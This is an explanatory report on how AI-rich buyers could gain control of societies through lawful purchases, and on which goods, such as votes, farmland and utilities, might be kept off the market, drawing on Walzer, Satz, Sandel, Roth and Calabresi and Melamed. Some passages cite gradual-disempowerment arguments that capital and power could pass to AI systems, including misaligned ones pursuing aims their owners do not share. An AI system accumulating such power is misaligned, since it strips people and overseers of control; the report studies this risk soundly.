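# Which goods should be kept off the market when AI-rich buyers can outbid everyone

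## How lawful purchases could leave most people without power

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may make a small number of owners far richer than everyone else. Very rich owners can buy things that give them power over other people, such as land, power stations, newspapers and controlling blocks of shares. If the sale is legal and the price is good, the current holder will often agree to it. Control of a society could therefore pass to a few people through voluntary sales, without theft, fraud or a coup. For related reasons, most countries already ban some sales, such as the sale of votes. The prospect of AI wealth raises the question of what else they should ban.

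An *AI-rich buyer* is a person, company, state or AI system whose spending power comes from owning or running advanced AI. A *buyout* means gaining control of something, such as a company, a town's farmland or a region's water, through voluntary, lawful purchases. *Disempowerment* means that most people lose real influence over the economy, the state and their own lives.

### How a buyout works

Suppose a valley's farmland belongs to 1,000 families, and a buyer offers each family twice what its land would otherwise fetch. Most accept, since each family is deciding only about its own plot, and one plot makes almost no difference to who controls the valley. After 900 sales, the buyer sets the rents and decides what the valley grows and who may work there. The 100 families who refused now live beside an owner they did not choose, on terms they can do little to change. Each sale has a small *externality*,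 the economists' term for an effect of a trade on people who took no part in it. Sellers have little reason to consider it, because refusing would cost a family the whole premium and barely slow the buyer.

On the day of the sale, the sellers are better off and the buyer's share of all wealth has not grown. The buyer has exchanged money for control of the land. The sellers could try to buy it back later, but they would need an owner willing to sell at a price they could meet, and they will be outbid if the buyer's wealth has grown faster than theirs in the meantime. A society-wide buyout can therefore happen only if the buyers' wealth keeps growing faster than everyone else's and the goods for sale include ones that give their owners control.

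### How fast a share can grow

A simple calculation shows roughly how long a buyer could take to acquire half of all wealth. Suppose the buyer starts with 1%, so everyone else together holds 99 times as much. If the buyer's wealth grows at a yearly rate *g* and everyone else's at a rate *r*, the ratio of the buyer's wealth to everyone else's grows by a factor of (1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*) each year. The buyer holds half of all wealth once this ratio has grown 99-fold, which takes ln 99 / ln[(1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*)] years. With everyone else's wealth growing at 2% a year, the results are as follows.

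| Growth of the buyer's wealth | Years until the buyer holds half | Years until the buyer holds 90% | Wealth of everyone else at the halfway point, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 61 | 90 | 3.3 times |
| 20% a year | 28 | 42 | 1.8 times |
| 30% a year | 19 | 28 | 1.5 times |

A buyout might meet little resistance partly because everyone else grows richer throughout, as the last column shows. In the slowest case, their wealth more than triples while their share of the total falls from 99% to 50%. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence without a sudden takeover, calls this *relative disempowerment*: people keep or even increase their purchasing power while losing their say over where the economy goes. The paper argues that rapid growth and apparent prosperity could hide the shift.

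The example assumes one buyer, steady rates, no taxes, no heirs who divide the fortune and no bad investments. Fortunes are messier in practice, but the gap in growth rates is real. The Swiss bank UBS (2026) put the wealth of the world's billionaires at a record $19.7 trillion in December 2026. Hong (2026), in *There are now a record 3,300 billionaires in the world*, gives the bank's figures for 440 "moonshot billionaires", people who put large sums into risky new technologies. They hold $5.6 trillion, or 28.4% of the total, and AI makes up nearly 40% of their wealth. Since 2020 their fortunes have grown by 19.3% a year, more than twice the rate for billionaires as a whole and close to the middle row of the table.

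That rate probably overstates how well the group did, since it leaves out people whose bets failed so badly that they are no longer billionaires. It also covers only a few years, mostly good ones for technology shares. But other counts point the same way. *今年只有科技富豪在赚钱* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language article on Bloomberg's index of the 500 richest people, reported in early October 2026 that about 100 technology billionaires had gained $845 billion in nine months, while the fortunes of the others shrank by $62 billion. Elon Musk alone gained $310 billion. *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide* (Gioino, 2026) drew on a different count, with a lower total of $15.1 trillion, and reported that 29 people hold more than a quarter of all billionaire wealth, up from 7% in 2017.

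These fortunes can also fall fast. The 500 people in Bloomberg's index lost 6% of their combined wealth between a peak in June and early October, and 杨 notes that Larry Ellison of Oracle, briefly the richest person in the world in September 2025, was $196 billion poorer a year later. None of the figures measure a share of *all* wealth, which is what the table tracks. They show that few people hold AI wealth and that it has lately grown much faster than other wealth, but not whether it can keep doing so for decades.

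### Why the gap might last

Until now, an economic check has worked against any such run. Trammell and Patel illustrate it with hammers in their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Capital, meaning everything productive other than labour, needs people to operate it. As hammers multiply, each extra one adds less because nobody has a free hand to swing it, while each worker's labour becomes more valuable. So when the rich save and invest, they push down the return on their own capital and push up other people's wages. Inequality may still grow for other reasons, but inequality from accumulating capital has tended to correct itself.

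Trammell and Patel direct this argument against the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth concentrates without limit unless wars, wasteful heirs or strong redistribution stop it. The evidence about the past favours them. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. They add that if it did, growth in the richest countries should have sped up over the centuries, but it has stayed roughly steady.

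They think Piketty will turn out to be right about the future. They define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines can make every good and service or a close substitute. Robots would then need no human workers to operate them, so their owners could keep adding more without driving down the return. Capital's share of all income, which has moved between 20% and 40% in developed countries, would climb towards 100%.

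Wealth would then determine income, and wealth is distributed far more unequally than wages. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the public shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the income Gini would level off at a very high figure, perhaps 0.95, compared with the highest on record for any country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. But the rich save more and earn more on their savings, partly because they can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers, so the gap would keep widening.

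The rows in the table above hold only if growth rates stay apart for a generation or more, and partial automation might not keep them apart that long. Trammell and Patel allow that if some important work still needs people, demand for those people could soar and labour's share of income could even rise. They also don't predict when full automation will come. But a buyer whose wealth grows at 30% a year needs the gap to last only 19 years, and could get most of the way there on a temporary lead.

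thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, a long reply on a blog, accepts that their conclusion follows from their premises and doubts the premises. They take for granted, the reply argues, that property rights will hold at any scale and that humans will remain the main owners of capital. Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, has objected that capital would more likely end up with AI systems, and thezvi agrees. If they are right, the identity of the buyer changes and most people's position gets worse.

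### From wealth to control

The danger depends on what rich buyers purchase, since dominating a market does not necessarily give a firm power over people's lives. Two firms produce most of America's carrots, as Trammell and Patel point out, but people don't worry about the carrot industry's influence over the state.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes how AI companies could buy assets across the rest of the economy, presenting this as a worst case rather than a forecast. In this scenario, governments that want growth and fear falling behind rivals exempt AI developers from rules on land use, energy and data, then support them with public money. That support lowers the developers' *cost of capital*, the return they must pay their funders, so they can bid more for the same asset. Suppose a power station earns $100 million a year indefinitely.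 A buyer that must pay its funders 8% a year can offer at most $1.25 billion, since 8% of that sum is $100 million. A buyer that must pay 5% can offer up to $2 billion. At any price in between, the favoured buyer makes a profit and the seller gets more than anyone else would pay, so both have reason to agree to the sale.

Carvalho expects AI companies to use this edge to acquire land, energy supply, chip makers and the firms that turn AI into business products. Suppliers and customers would want to join because regulation is lighter inside the favoured sector. He calls the result an "AI black hole", a parallel economy that absorbs much of the ordinary one in small steps that attract little political attention. He also describes what economists call *hold-up*. Once a company has cut its staff and rebuilt its operations around an AI supplier, the supplier can raise its prices and take most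 of the profit. Although hold-up is not itself a purchase, it can lead to one, because the company is then worth less and its owners may be relieved to sell.

This risk depends largely on AI staying expensive to build. If small organisations can run equally good systems on their own machines, the leading developers lose their market power. Carvalho thought this more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025. He also thought profits could then move to the companies that sell AI applications, where they would be less concentrated but still highly so. 杨 reports that a funding round in June 2026 valued the AI developer Anthropic at $965 billion, which suggests that investors do not expect the leaders' profits to disappear.

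Kulveit and colleagues extend the same competition to the things people need to live. AI systems and the businesses built on them compete with households for land, energy and raw materials. If the AI side of the economy earns more from each acre and each unit of energy, it can outbid households, and markets will direct those resources to it. Food and housing could become harder to afford even as total economic output reaches record levels. Markets might also stop serving people whose share of total spending has become small, and let the supply chains they depend on decay. Kulveit and colleagues call this stage *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. This can happen without anyone taking anything by force, as when a landlord sells to a higher bidder and the tenant, who was not a party to the sale, has to look for another home.

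Wealth can lawfully become political power in several ways. Carvalho lists lobbying, patronage, donations and spending on persuasion, and adds that as wages shrink, governments lose income tax and must look to the AI sector for revenue, which gives that sector a say in what the state pays for. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this also weakens governments' reason to listen to their citizens, whom they have long needed as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to oil states, which can fund themselves without taxing their people and tend to be less answerable to them.

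Kulveit and colleagues describe an outcome in which humans as a whole lose power, which critics have contested. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of their paper, points out that somebody will own the AI systems and collect the income from them, so the likelier result is extreme power for a few people, unless the systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their owners do not share. This objection seems sound, but people who own no capital would still have little power in that outcome. It also brings Kulveit and colleagues' account closer to Carvalho's picture of a small owning class.

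### Whether markets and voters would prevent it

In their August 2026 paper *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib argue that such warnings leave out the institutions that have proved similar predictions wrong. Marx predicted that the growth of early industrial fortunes would end in crisis, but wages rose and democracies built welfare states. Goldstein and Salib expect markets under democratic government to cope with AI too, for reasons directly relevant to the buyout.

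They argue first that trade can move resources away from their initial owners, who sell to those who can make better use of them. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. An owner who hoards a resource and waits for a better price gives others a reason to invent a substitute. If markets don't disperse power, governments can break up the firms that hold it, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

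If AI displaces most workers, most voters will want taxes that redistribute income, because they do not want to starve. People who receive a large share of AI income this way remain the economy's main customers, so production continues to follow their wishes. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, likewise favour spreading the ownership of capital or the income from it, which would reduce the AI-rich buyer's wealth instead of limiting what it can buy. Goldstein and Salib suggest that extreme concentration makes redistribution politically easier, because if one private company owned all the AI labour in a country, a majority could vote to expropriate it and share the proceeds.

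They also dispute the comparison with oil states. Those governments typically own the oil and need few citizens to extract it, whereas a government that taxes privately owned AI still depends on its citizens to run the systems and hand over the revenue. Democratic leaders, they argue, cannot stay in office by enriching a small circle, as autocrats can, because they need the support of about half the electorate. Private favours for so many people cost too much, and public goods such as roads, schools and research are a cheaper way to keep a majority's support.

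Of these arguments, the one from trade gives the least protection against a buyout. Trade moves a resource to whoever will pay most for it, and an AI-rich buyer can by definition pay a great deal. Goldstein and Salib themselves acknowledge that an outcome can be efficient in money terms but poor for welfare, because a dollar means less to the rich. Substitutes helped reduce the power of the old oil and steel fortunes, but nobody can invent a substitute for the only harbour on a coast or for a majority in parliament.

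Taxes and break-ups are more serious answers. Both have worked, and a democracy that used them early could stop the process in the table long before the halfway point. But lawmakers have to pass the tax, and a regulator or a court has to order the break-up and see it through. These remedies therefore depend on votes, lawmakers and officials not having been for sale. Trammell and Patel apply the same condition to redistribution, which they think is feasible "as long as democracy lasts".

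Goldstein and Salib warn that if AI systems might one day vote, whoever could afford the most computing power would command the most votes, and that buying elections this way would break the mechanisms they rely on. They propose writing safeguards into constitutions, where ordinary majorities can't remove them. Their reasoning applies to any way of turning money into control over lawmaking, whether or not AI systems vote, and some ways are cheaper than buying an election. A majority of the electorate may be too many people to buy, as they argue, but far fewer people decide whether to pass a bill or enforce it. The investor Paul Graham, whom thezvi quotes, lists tilted elections, bribes for pardons and the purchase of news media as ways the rich turn money into political power. Buying a newspaper is generally legal, although bribery is a crime almost everywhere.

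The order of purchases also matters, because a buyer who first acquires influence over legislators and regulators can accumulate the rest with little interference, while one who starts with land and factories still faces voters who can tax them. The faster this happens, the fewer chances voters have to notice the trend and act on it. There are about fifteen four-year terms of government in 61 years, but fewer than five in 19 years. So even on Goldstein and Salib's own argument, a society that wants to leave most things to the market has to keep some things out of it, and the rule has to be in place before anyone is rich enough to buy influence over the people who would make it.

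## Tests for whether a good should be for sale

Philosophers and economists have long argued about which goods should stay off the market, usually citing kidneys, sex, surrogacy or child labour. They usually worry that a poor person will sell something out of need, or that a good will lose its worth once people pay for it. Neither worry applies to the families who sell their farms in the valley. They know what they are selling, they get twice the going price, and farmland is an ordinary thing to sell. To flag these sales, a test has to cover more than the seller and the good, and only some existing tests do.

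### Walzer and Okun on what money may buy

In *Money and Commodities*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Spheres of Justice*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer asks what money can buy before he asks how it is distributed, because how much an unequal distribution matters depends on what money can buy. He argues that every society has *blocked exchanges*, which are sales that law or custom forbids. *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a blogger's summary of the chapter, lists typical examples, including the sale of human beings, votes, officials' decisions, criminal justice, freedom of speech and religion, and exemption from military service or jury duty. One of Walzer's cases is the American draft of 1863, which let a conscript stay at home if he paid $300, a year's wages for a labourer according to the philosopher Michael Sandel's *What Money Can't Buy* (1998).

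Walzer's theory rests on a distinction between monopoly and dominance. A group has a *monopoly* of a good when it holds the good against all rivals. A good is *dominant* when the people who have it can use it to get many other goods. Money is dominant where it buys verdicts, offices and exemption from military service. Reformers usually attack monopoly by distributing the good more evenly. Walzer expects inequality to return as soon as people start trading again, so he would rather attack dominance. He accepts that some people may be much richer than others, as long as their money cannot buy power over courts and parliaments. Spreading the ownership of AI capital, as Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka propose, would work against monopoly, while a ban on selling votes works against dominance.

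The economist Arthur Okun drew a similar line in *Equality and Efficiency* (1975), between a domain of rights and a domain of dollars. He knew that this line rules out some beneficial trades. In his example of jury trials, quoted on Reed College's course page *Economics 201*, the state could share the savings with defendants who gave up their right to an expensive trial, and both sides would gain. A society that treats jury trial as a right deliberately forgoes this gain. Okun thought that votes trading at the price of toasters would be worth no more than toasters. He had no formula for where to draw the line. At the end of the book, in a passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Equality vs. efficiency*, he expected democracies to keep looking for better boundaries without ever solving the problem.

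Walzer decides whether a good should be for sale by what it means to the people who share it. *Money and Complex Equality* (Waldron, 1995) replies that Walzer was wrong to sort goods mainly by whether money may buy them, and that people should question the meanings themselves. In practice, shared meanings also give no reason to block a buyout of farmland, shares or power stations, because most people already think of these as things to buy and sell. The dominance half of Walzer's theory is more useful here because it depends on what an owner can do with a good, whatever people think the good means.

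### Goods that a sale degrades

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson also starts from the nature of goods. People value different things in different ways, and she thinks freedom includes being able to value each thing properly. In *A Mistake in the Commodification Debate*, Semrau (2017) explains Anderson's view that some goods can have their full value only where market norms do not govern them. On this view, the state may restrict a trade if that leaves people freer to value things in ways they endorse on reflection. Anderson's best-known example is paid surrogacy. She argues that the contract requires a woman to suppress her love for the child she is carrying, and so turns pregnancy away from the bond it should lead to.

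The legal scholar Margaret Radin, who ties the limits of markets to what people need to flourish, saw that bans on sales can hurt the people they are meant to protect, a problem she called the *double bind*. Legal prostitution may deepen the oppression of women, but a ban keeps some women in circumstances they consider worse. Limits on buyouts cause a milder form of the same problem. A family that is barred from selling its farm to the highest bidder loses the extra money that bidder would have paid, though it keeps the farm and the living it makes there.

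Sandel separates two objections to selling a good. One is *coercion*, which he later called unfairness. A peasant who sells a kidney to feed his family agrees only because he has no decent alternative. This objection disappears if the background conditions become fair. The other is *corruption*, the idea that buying and selling degrades certain goods. It applies to rich and poor sellers alike, and critics have to argue it separately for each good because it depends on what the good is for, which Sandel admits people disagree about. He also warns that even if a sale is morally wrong, the law shouldn't necessarily ban it, since a ban has drawbacks of its own.

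Sandel shows that it is hard to say what is wrong with selling votes. Suppose a party boss pays a voter $500, and a candidate promises the same voter a $500 tax cut. Sandel considers three possible differences and rejects each one. The tax cut comes from public money, but that seems worse than using private money. The candidate may break the promise, but a 50% chance of $500 is still worth $250. The promise is made openly, unlike the bribe, but a legal market in votes would be open too. Casino promoters in Washington State proposed something similar in the 1990s, when they sponsored a ballot measure that would have given 10% of casino profits to the people who voted in the election. Sandel concludes that if democracy is only a way of adding up private interests, there is no good reason to forbid the sale of votes. He supports the ban because he thinks citizens should deliberate about the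 common good, which a paid voter has stopped doing.

An AI-rich buyer could afford to make an offer like the casinos' to a whole electorate. By Sandel's argument, the offer would be wrong, but so would much of ordinary campaigning. A lawmaker who wants to stop such offers without banning ordinary campaigning needs a test that accounts for how much power the buyer gains.

### Satz's four parameters

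The philosopher Debra Satz rejects using a good's meaning to decide whether it should be for sale. People object to "blood diamonds" because they pay for civil wars, not because of what diamonds mean. In *Noxious Markets* (2010), a chapter of *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, she judges markets by whether they leave people able to deal with one another as equals, by which she means without having to beg or push others around. She calls a market *noxious* if it scores high on at least one of four parameters. Two describe the conditions that give rise to the market, and two describe its results.

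- **Weak agency.** Some of the people involved do not understand the deal, or someone else makes it for them. A woman who has never been pregnant cannot know how she will feel about giving up a child, and parents who send a child to work are selling someone else's time. Satz also includes people who are affected by a trade but have no part in it, such as later generations in a country that sells its rainforest timber.
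- **Vulnerability.** One side needs the deal far more than the other, as when a desperate owner sells at a fire-sale price or a few suppliers control something that everyone urgently needs. In a famine in Bangladesh, the price of rice rose out of poor people's reach, while rich households collected rice from their tenants as rent and had some left over to sell.
- **Extreme harm to individuals.** The market leaves someone below a basic minimum. Satz borrows a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen between *welfare interests*, which concern how well a person's life goes, and *agency interests*, which concern the person's say in it. A kind dictator could satisfy all of someone's basic welfare interests and none of their agency interests.
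- **Extreme harm to society.** The market undermines people's standing as equals. Widespread child labour does this by producing adults who cannot take a full part in public life, and a market in votes does it directly.

A high score does not settle what to do, because better information may fix weak agency and extra income may reduce vulnerability. Satz reserves bans mainly for markets that cannot coexist with equal citizenship, such as those in votes, slaves and bonded labour. In a draft of *Noxious Markets*, she adds that some trades look harmless individually but do damage once they become common. A poor family may be better off if its children work, but when many families do the same, adult wages fall until other poor parents have no choice but to send their children to work too. The farm sales in the valley follow the same pattern, although the sellers are not poor.

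Critics object that Satz's parameters have no thresholds. Brouwer (2014), in *Discussing Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, points out that weak agency and vulnerability are widespread. Many people who buy fast food don't know how it will affect their health, and some people who buy fruit are very poor, yet few would call either market noxious. The philosopher Rutger Claassen, whom Brouwer discusses, concludes that only the harmful results matter and that the other two parameters merely describe common causes of them. Brouwer is not convinced, because deceiving customers or advertising to small children seems wrong even when nobody suffers extreme harm. But he agrees that Satz offers no way to tell the bad cases from the ordinary ones. Satz concedes that she has neither set numerical cut-offs nor ranked the parameters, and she leaves both tasks to politics. Robeyns (2012), in *Roth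 and Satz on repugnant/noxious markets*, thinks it sensible to rely on judgement but worries that the people judging may not be representative of everyone involved.

In a review of the book, *Debra Satz, Why Some Things Should not Be for Sale*, Fleurbaey suggests applying the parameters to individual trades, since bad trades occur even in the market for food. That would catch a shop selling spoiled meat, but it would miss a buyout, because each of the 900 farm sales looks fine by itself. The lack of thresholds is also a more serious problem for a buyout than for Satz's own cases. Her framework can explain why there should be a limit, but a lawmaker would still have to decide how many farms are too many, because the first sale does no visible harm and the nine-hundredth leaves one owner in charge.

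### Roth on repugnance

The economist Alvin Roth calls a transaction *repugnant* if some people want to make it and others want to prevent it. In *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (Roth, 2007), he treats this aversion as a constraint on market design, as real as the limits of technology. In 1998, for example, Californians voted by 60% to 40% to ban restaurants from serving horsemeat, while the sale of pet food containing it apparently remained legal. Roth's list of transactions that people find repugnant, or once did, includes vote selling, bribery, ticket scalping and slavery. Attitudes can change in either direction. Charging interest and buying life insurance became respectable, while indentured servitude, once a common way to pay for passage to America, became illegal.

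People often object to a transfer only when money is involved. Many who admire people for donating a kidney are appalled by selling one. Roth and his colleagues therefore helped design exchanges that involve no payment. If two patients each have a willing but incompatible donor, each can receive a kidney from the other's donor. The patients get much of what a market would have given them, and few people object.

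Robeyns criticises Roth for leaving values out of his analysis, which means Roth cannot say when repugnance is a good reason for a ban. Repugnance is a poor guide to whether a sale gives the buyer power over other people. A kidney sale horrifies many people but gives the buyer no control over anyone, while the sale of a port to a foreign company may pass with little notice. Repugnance is more useful for predicting which bans the public will support. But if lawmakers wait for the public to be disgusted by a buyout, most of the purchases may be complete before they act.

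### If you may give it away, may you sell it?

The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reject almost everything above. In *If You May Do It for Free, You May Do It for Money* (2016), a chapter of their book *Markets without Limits*, they argue that payment never turns a permissible act into a wrong one, so there are no goods that people may own and give away but may not sell. They accept that nobody should sell child pornography, because nobody should have it. They also accept limits that come from special circumstances, such as a shop's duty not to sell a baseball bat to a man who has just said he will kill his girlfriend with it. In both cases, giving the thing away would also be wrong.

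Brennan and Jaworski apply this to votes. In their example, Mary does not plan to vote, and her friend Natalie offers her $100 to vote for every Democrat on the ballot. They say that if Mary may vote that way for free, she may do it for $100. Mary and Natalie both seem to gain. The economist James Tobin, whom Satz quotes, remarked that any good graduate student could prove that buyers and sellers of votes both gain.

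In the example, Mary keeps her ballot and marks it as a friend has asked, which people can lawfully do for free. Satz notes in her draft that people may not give their votes away either, but that is true of the ballot itself, so it doesn't resolve the example.

Voting as a friend asks can be harmless as an unpaid favour, but allowing votes to be sold can let one buyer control the outcome. In a town of 1,000 voters, a buyer who pays 501 of them $100 each spends $50,100 and can then decide every question put to a vote. The other 499 receive nothing and must live under the result. Unpaid favours rarely give anyone this much control, because few people have 501 friends who would vote as they asked, whereas a buyer can also pay strangers.

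Semrau argues, against both sides of the debate, that we can't tell whether a market should exist by inspecting its transactions, because the answer depends on how the world with the market compares with the best available world without it. He imagines a market in apples in which every trade is blameless, yet everyone's well-being falls from level 10 to level 2 after it opens. That market should close, but the same comparison can count against banning a bad market if the ban would lead to something worse.

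For votes, the comparison favours a ban. In the model in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012), any trade in votes ends with one person deciding the outcome, and people are worse off on the whole than under simple majority voting. Archer, Engelen and Ivanković (2019) argued that restricting a vote market to prevent rule by the rich also removes the benefits that were supposed to justify the market. In *Markets with Just a Few Limits* (2015), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the legal scholar Ilya Somin accepted Brennan and Jaworski's main thesis but rejected their defence of vote buying, judging a complete ban likely to be better than any realistic alternative.

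Brennan and Jaworski's principle can accommodate limits on buyouts, because on their account it is wrong to buy what it is wrong to have. If no private person should control a majority of a town's votes, having that control is wrong whether the person bought the votes or received them as gifts. A law that forbids sales but permits gifts encourages buyers to arrange "gifts" and return the favour later. Some goods therefore need to be *inalienable* in the strict sense, meaning the holder may neither sell them nor give them away.

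### Which tests catch a buyout

Rousseau wrote that no citizen should be rich enough to buy another, or so poor as to have to sell himself. Most modern tests address the second concern, the poverty of the seller. If sellers are comfortable and know what they are doing, Sandel's coercion objection and Satz's concern with vulnerable sellers do not apply. Arguments about degradation may justify keeping votes and public offices off the market, but they are hard to apply to a power station. Okun would keep rights off the market, but a power station is property. Satz's criterion of weak agency still applies in one respect, because it also covers people affected by a sale they had no part in.

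The most important tests here are Walzer's dominance and Satz's harm to society. In *Democracy & "Noxious" Markets* (Satz, 2023), Satz sets aside every other objection by imagining a market in votes where buyers and sellers are fully informed, have equal market power and all get what they want. She argues that this market would still be wrong because it would distort the rule of one person, one vote, and because voters would be selling something they do not fully own as individuals.

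The same essay contains an argument that also applies to land and jobs. Adam Smith praised markets because they freed workers from dependence on a single lord. A tradesman with a thousand customers did not have to obey any one of them. A large enough buyout undoes this, because once one buyer owns the valley's farms, everyone who wants to work there depends on a single owner again. Sen's distinction explains how the sellers can be richer and still have lost something basic, because their agency interests may not be satisfied even though their welfare interests are.

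But neither idea gives a lawmaker a way to judge a particular good. Almost any asset gives its owner some advantage over other people, and Satz wrote mainly about votes, schools and work, whose connection to equal citizenship is easier to see than that of a port or a database.

### The four questions

The following four questions turn these arguments into a working test. The set is original to this report.

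1. **Does the good give power over others?** This comes from Walzer's idea of dominance and from Satz's standard that people should be able to deal with one another without begging or being pushed around.
2. **Does a sale harm people who did not sell?** Satz includes harm to third parties among her parameters, and the vote example shows how such harm can grow from trades that look harmless one at a time.
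3. **Is supply fixed?** Walzer's monopoly and Satz's worry about goods with few suppliers both matter more when nobody can produce a substitute.
4. **Is the sale hard to undo?** Satz is wary of deals whose consequences people cannot foresee, and a mistake costs less if the seller can reverse it, which the valley's families may be unable to do.

The first question matters most for a buyout, since a good that gives no power cannot help anyone take control. If all four answers are yes, the case for keeping the good off the market is strong. If a good gives power but others can produce more of it, competition or a tax may be enough. Each question needs two answers, one for a single sale and one for all the sales a very rich buyer could afford. Even four clear answers do not replace Semrau's comparison with what would happen under a ban.

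Roth lists the sale of kidneys and the sale of votes as repugnant transactions, and most countries forbid both. But the answers to the four questions differ for kidneys and votes.

| Question | Kidney | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Power over others? | No | Yes, a majority makes rules for everyone |
| Harm to people who did not sell? | Possibly, through credit and donation | Yes, they must obey the result |
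| Fixed supply? | No, most people could spare one | Yes, each citizen has one |
| Hard to undo? | Yes, for the seller | One vote, no; a majority, possibly |

A market in kidneys can make life harder for people who never wanted to sell one. Fleurbaey recounts Satz's example of poor people in India whom lenders refused credit because they would not offer their organs as security. Roth reports another worry, that payment would discourage people from donating organs for free. Both are reasons for caution, but neither has much to do with buyers gaining control over other people. A billionaire who bought 10,000 kidneys would have no authority over anyone. The case for banning the trade therefore has to rest on Sandel's objections about coercion and corruption or on Satz's concern for poor and badly informed sellers, and regulation or higher incomes might ease some of those problems.

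With votes, the answer to the last question depends on how many the buyer has. Someone who sells a vote this year can cast the next one freely. But a buyer with 501 votes out of 1,000 may be able to change the election rules before the sellers can vote again. Giving every citizen a second ballot would not help, since the buyer would need twice as many.

One weakness of the four questions, and of Satz's parameters, is that they don't define how much power is too much. Majority rule provides a threshold for votes, but land has no natural threshold. A buyer could control the valley with only 300 of its 1,000 farms if those farms included all the wells.

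## Choosing between a ban, a ration, a cap and a tax

Lawmakers who want to keep one buyer from controlling the valley have several options. They could forbid anyone to sell farmland, or give each family an equal plot that it may not transfer. They could cap the number of farms or wells that one owner may hold, or let only residents buy. The town could own the wells. Or the government could leave land sales unrestricted and tax the buyer's fortune. These options differ in how much ordinary trade they stop and in how well they keep working as the buyer gets richer.

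### Charging for the harm or forbidding the sale

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguish three ways the law can protect what people hold. Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants the thing must buy it from the holder at a price they both accept. Under a *liability rule*, someone may take or damage it without the holder's consent if they pay a price that a court or other public body sets. Under an *inalienability rule*, the law forbids the sale even if both sides want it. The same house can come under all three, since the owner may sell it to a neighbour, the state may take it and pay compensation, and the law may not recognise a sale that the owner agreed to while drunk.

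Farmland usually comes under a property rule, which lets the buyout go ahead. The people a sale harms could in theory pay the seller to refuse, but each would rather let the others pay. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a landowner wants to sell to a polluter, which would lower the value of many neighbouring plots. The state could tax the sale at its estimate of the damage, so that the sale goes through only if the polluter values the land enough to pay the tax on top of the price. They think a ban makes more sense in two situations. One is when so many neighbours would suffer that nobody would pay the tax, so calculating it would be wasted effort. The other is when the harm has no price that people would accept as objective, so the state has nothing to base a tax on.

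A town's loss of control over its own affairs is one of these unpriceable harms. Asking residents what they would pay to keep control would understate the harm, because people can offer only what they have. Calabresi and Melamed point out that willingness to pay, and therefore the efficient outcome, depends on wealth. An AI-rich buyer's growing fortune also weakens any charge set in dollars, but not a ban or a cap on quantity. A fortune that grows by 30% a year is about ten times as large after nine years, so a charge that would once have taken half of it then takes about a twentieth.

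A ban need not imply that sellers are bad judges of their own interests. Calabresi and Melamed mention Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, and citizens who pass a bill of rights so that they cannot give in to a later temptation. The valley's families could vote for a ban for a similar reason, though each would mainly be guarding against sales by the other 999. But bans also redistribute wealth, whatever reason lawmakers give for them, and Calabresi and Melamed advise suspicion for this reason. For instance, if outsiders may not buy farmland, local farmers who want to expand will pay less for it.

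Opponents of restraints on sale would rather punish owners who use their property to do harm. The right to sell is part of what makes land worth owning, and most large buyers do no harm. If the valley's new owner cuts off a farm's water, a court can order the owner to restore it. This approach is better where harm is easy to see and reverse, and where the courts stay independent of the owner. It works less well when the owner never has to break the law. Tenants who fear losing their leases will do as the owner wishes without any threat, and few will sue the only landlord in the valley.

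*Limited Inalienability Rules* (Porat and Sugarman, 2019) describes a milder rule than a ban. Sellers may transfer a good but keep a right, which they cannot sign away, to take it back later without a penalty. This would help with goods whose sale is a problem mainly because it is hard to undo. It would do less for the valley, since a family that reclaimed its farm would still live beside the owner of 899 others, and a family that had spent the money might have no way to repay it.

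### Caps, eligible buyers and public ownership

A cap stops only the purchases that build toward one owner's control. If nobody may own more than 20 of the valley's 1,000 farms, there will always be at least 50 owners, and families can still sell to each other or to newcomers. Sellers lose the premium a would-be monopolist would pay, but they can still sell their land at the ordinary price and leave farming.

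Lawmakers have to decide what the cap counts. Twenty farms are too many if they include every well in the valley, so the valley might need a separate limit on wells. The cap should also cover leases, loans and options to buy, because a lender to all 50 owners could dictate terms to them without owning any farms. The cap works better as a share of the total than as a sum of money, because a fixed sum would soon become too strict if prices rose, or too loose if they fell.

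Limits on who may buy are simpler to apply. An official who registers a sale can check that the buyer lives in the valley without tracing everything else the buyer owns. But who the buyer is may have little to do with the danger. A rule against foreign buyers would exclude a family from abroad that wants one farm, yet let a domestic AI company buy every farm. Such limits make most sense where the danger comes from one kind of buyer, such as a company bidding for control of the agency that regulates it. Elsewhere, they need to be combined with a cap.

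Public ownership suits things that can't be usefully divided, such as a valley's only reservoir. Governments can acquire these under a liability rule, which lets them compel a sale at a price set by a public body. Calabresi and Melamed explain why compulsion might be needed. Suppose 1,000 people each own a plot worth $8,000 to them, and each of the 100,000 residents of a nearby town would pay $100 to turn the land into a park. The park is worth $10 million to the town and would cost the owners $8 million, so everyone could gain. If enough owners hold out for more than $10,000, the deal collapses, but compulsory purchase would let it go ahead.

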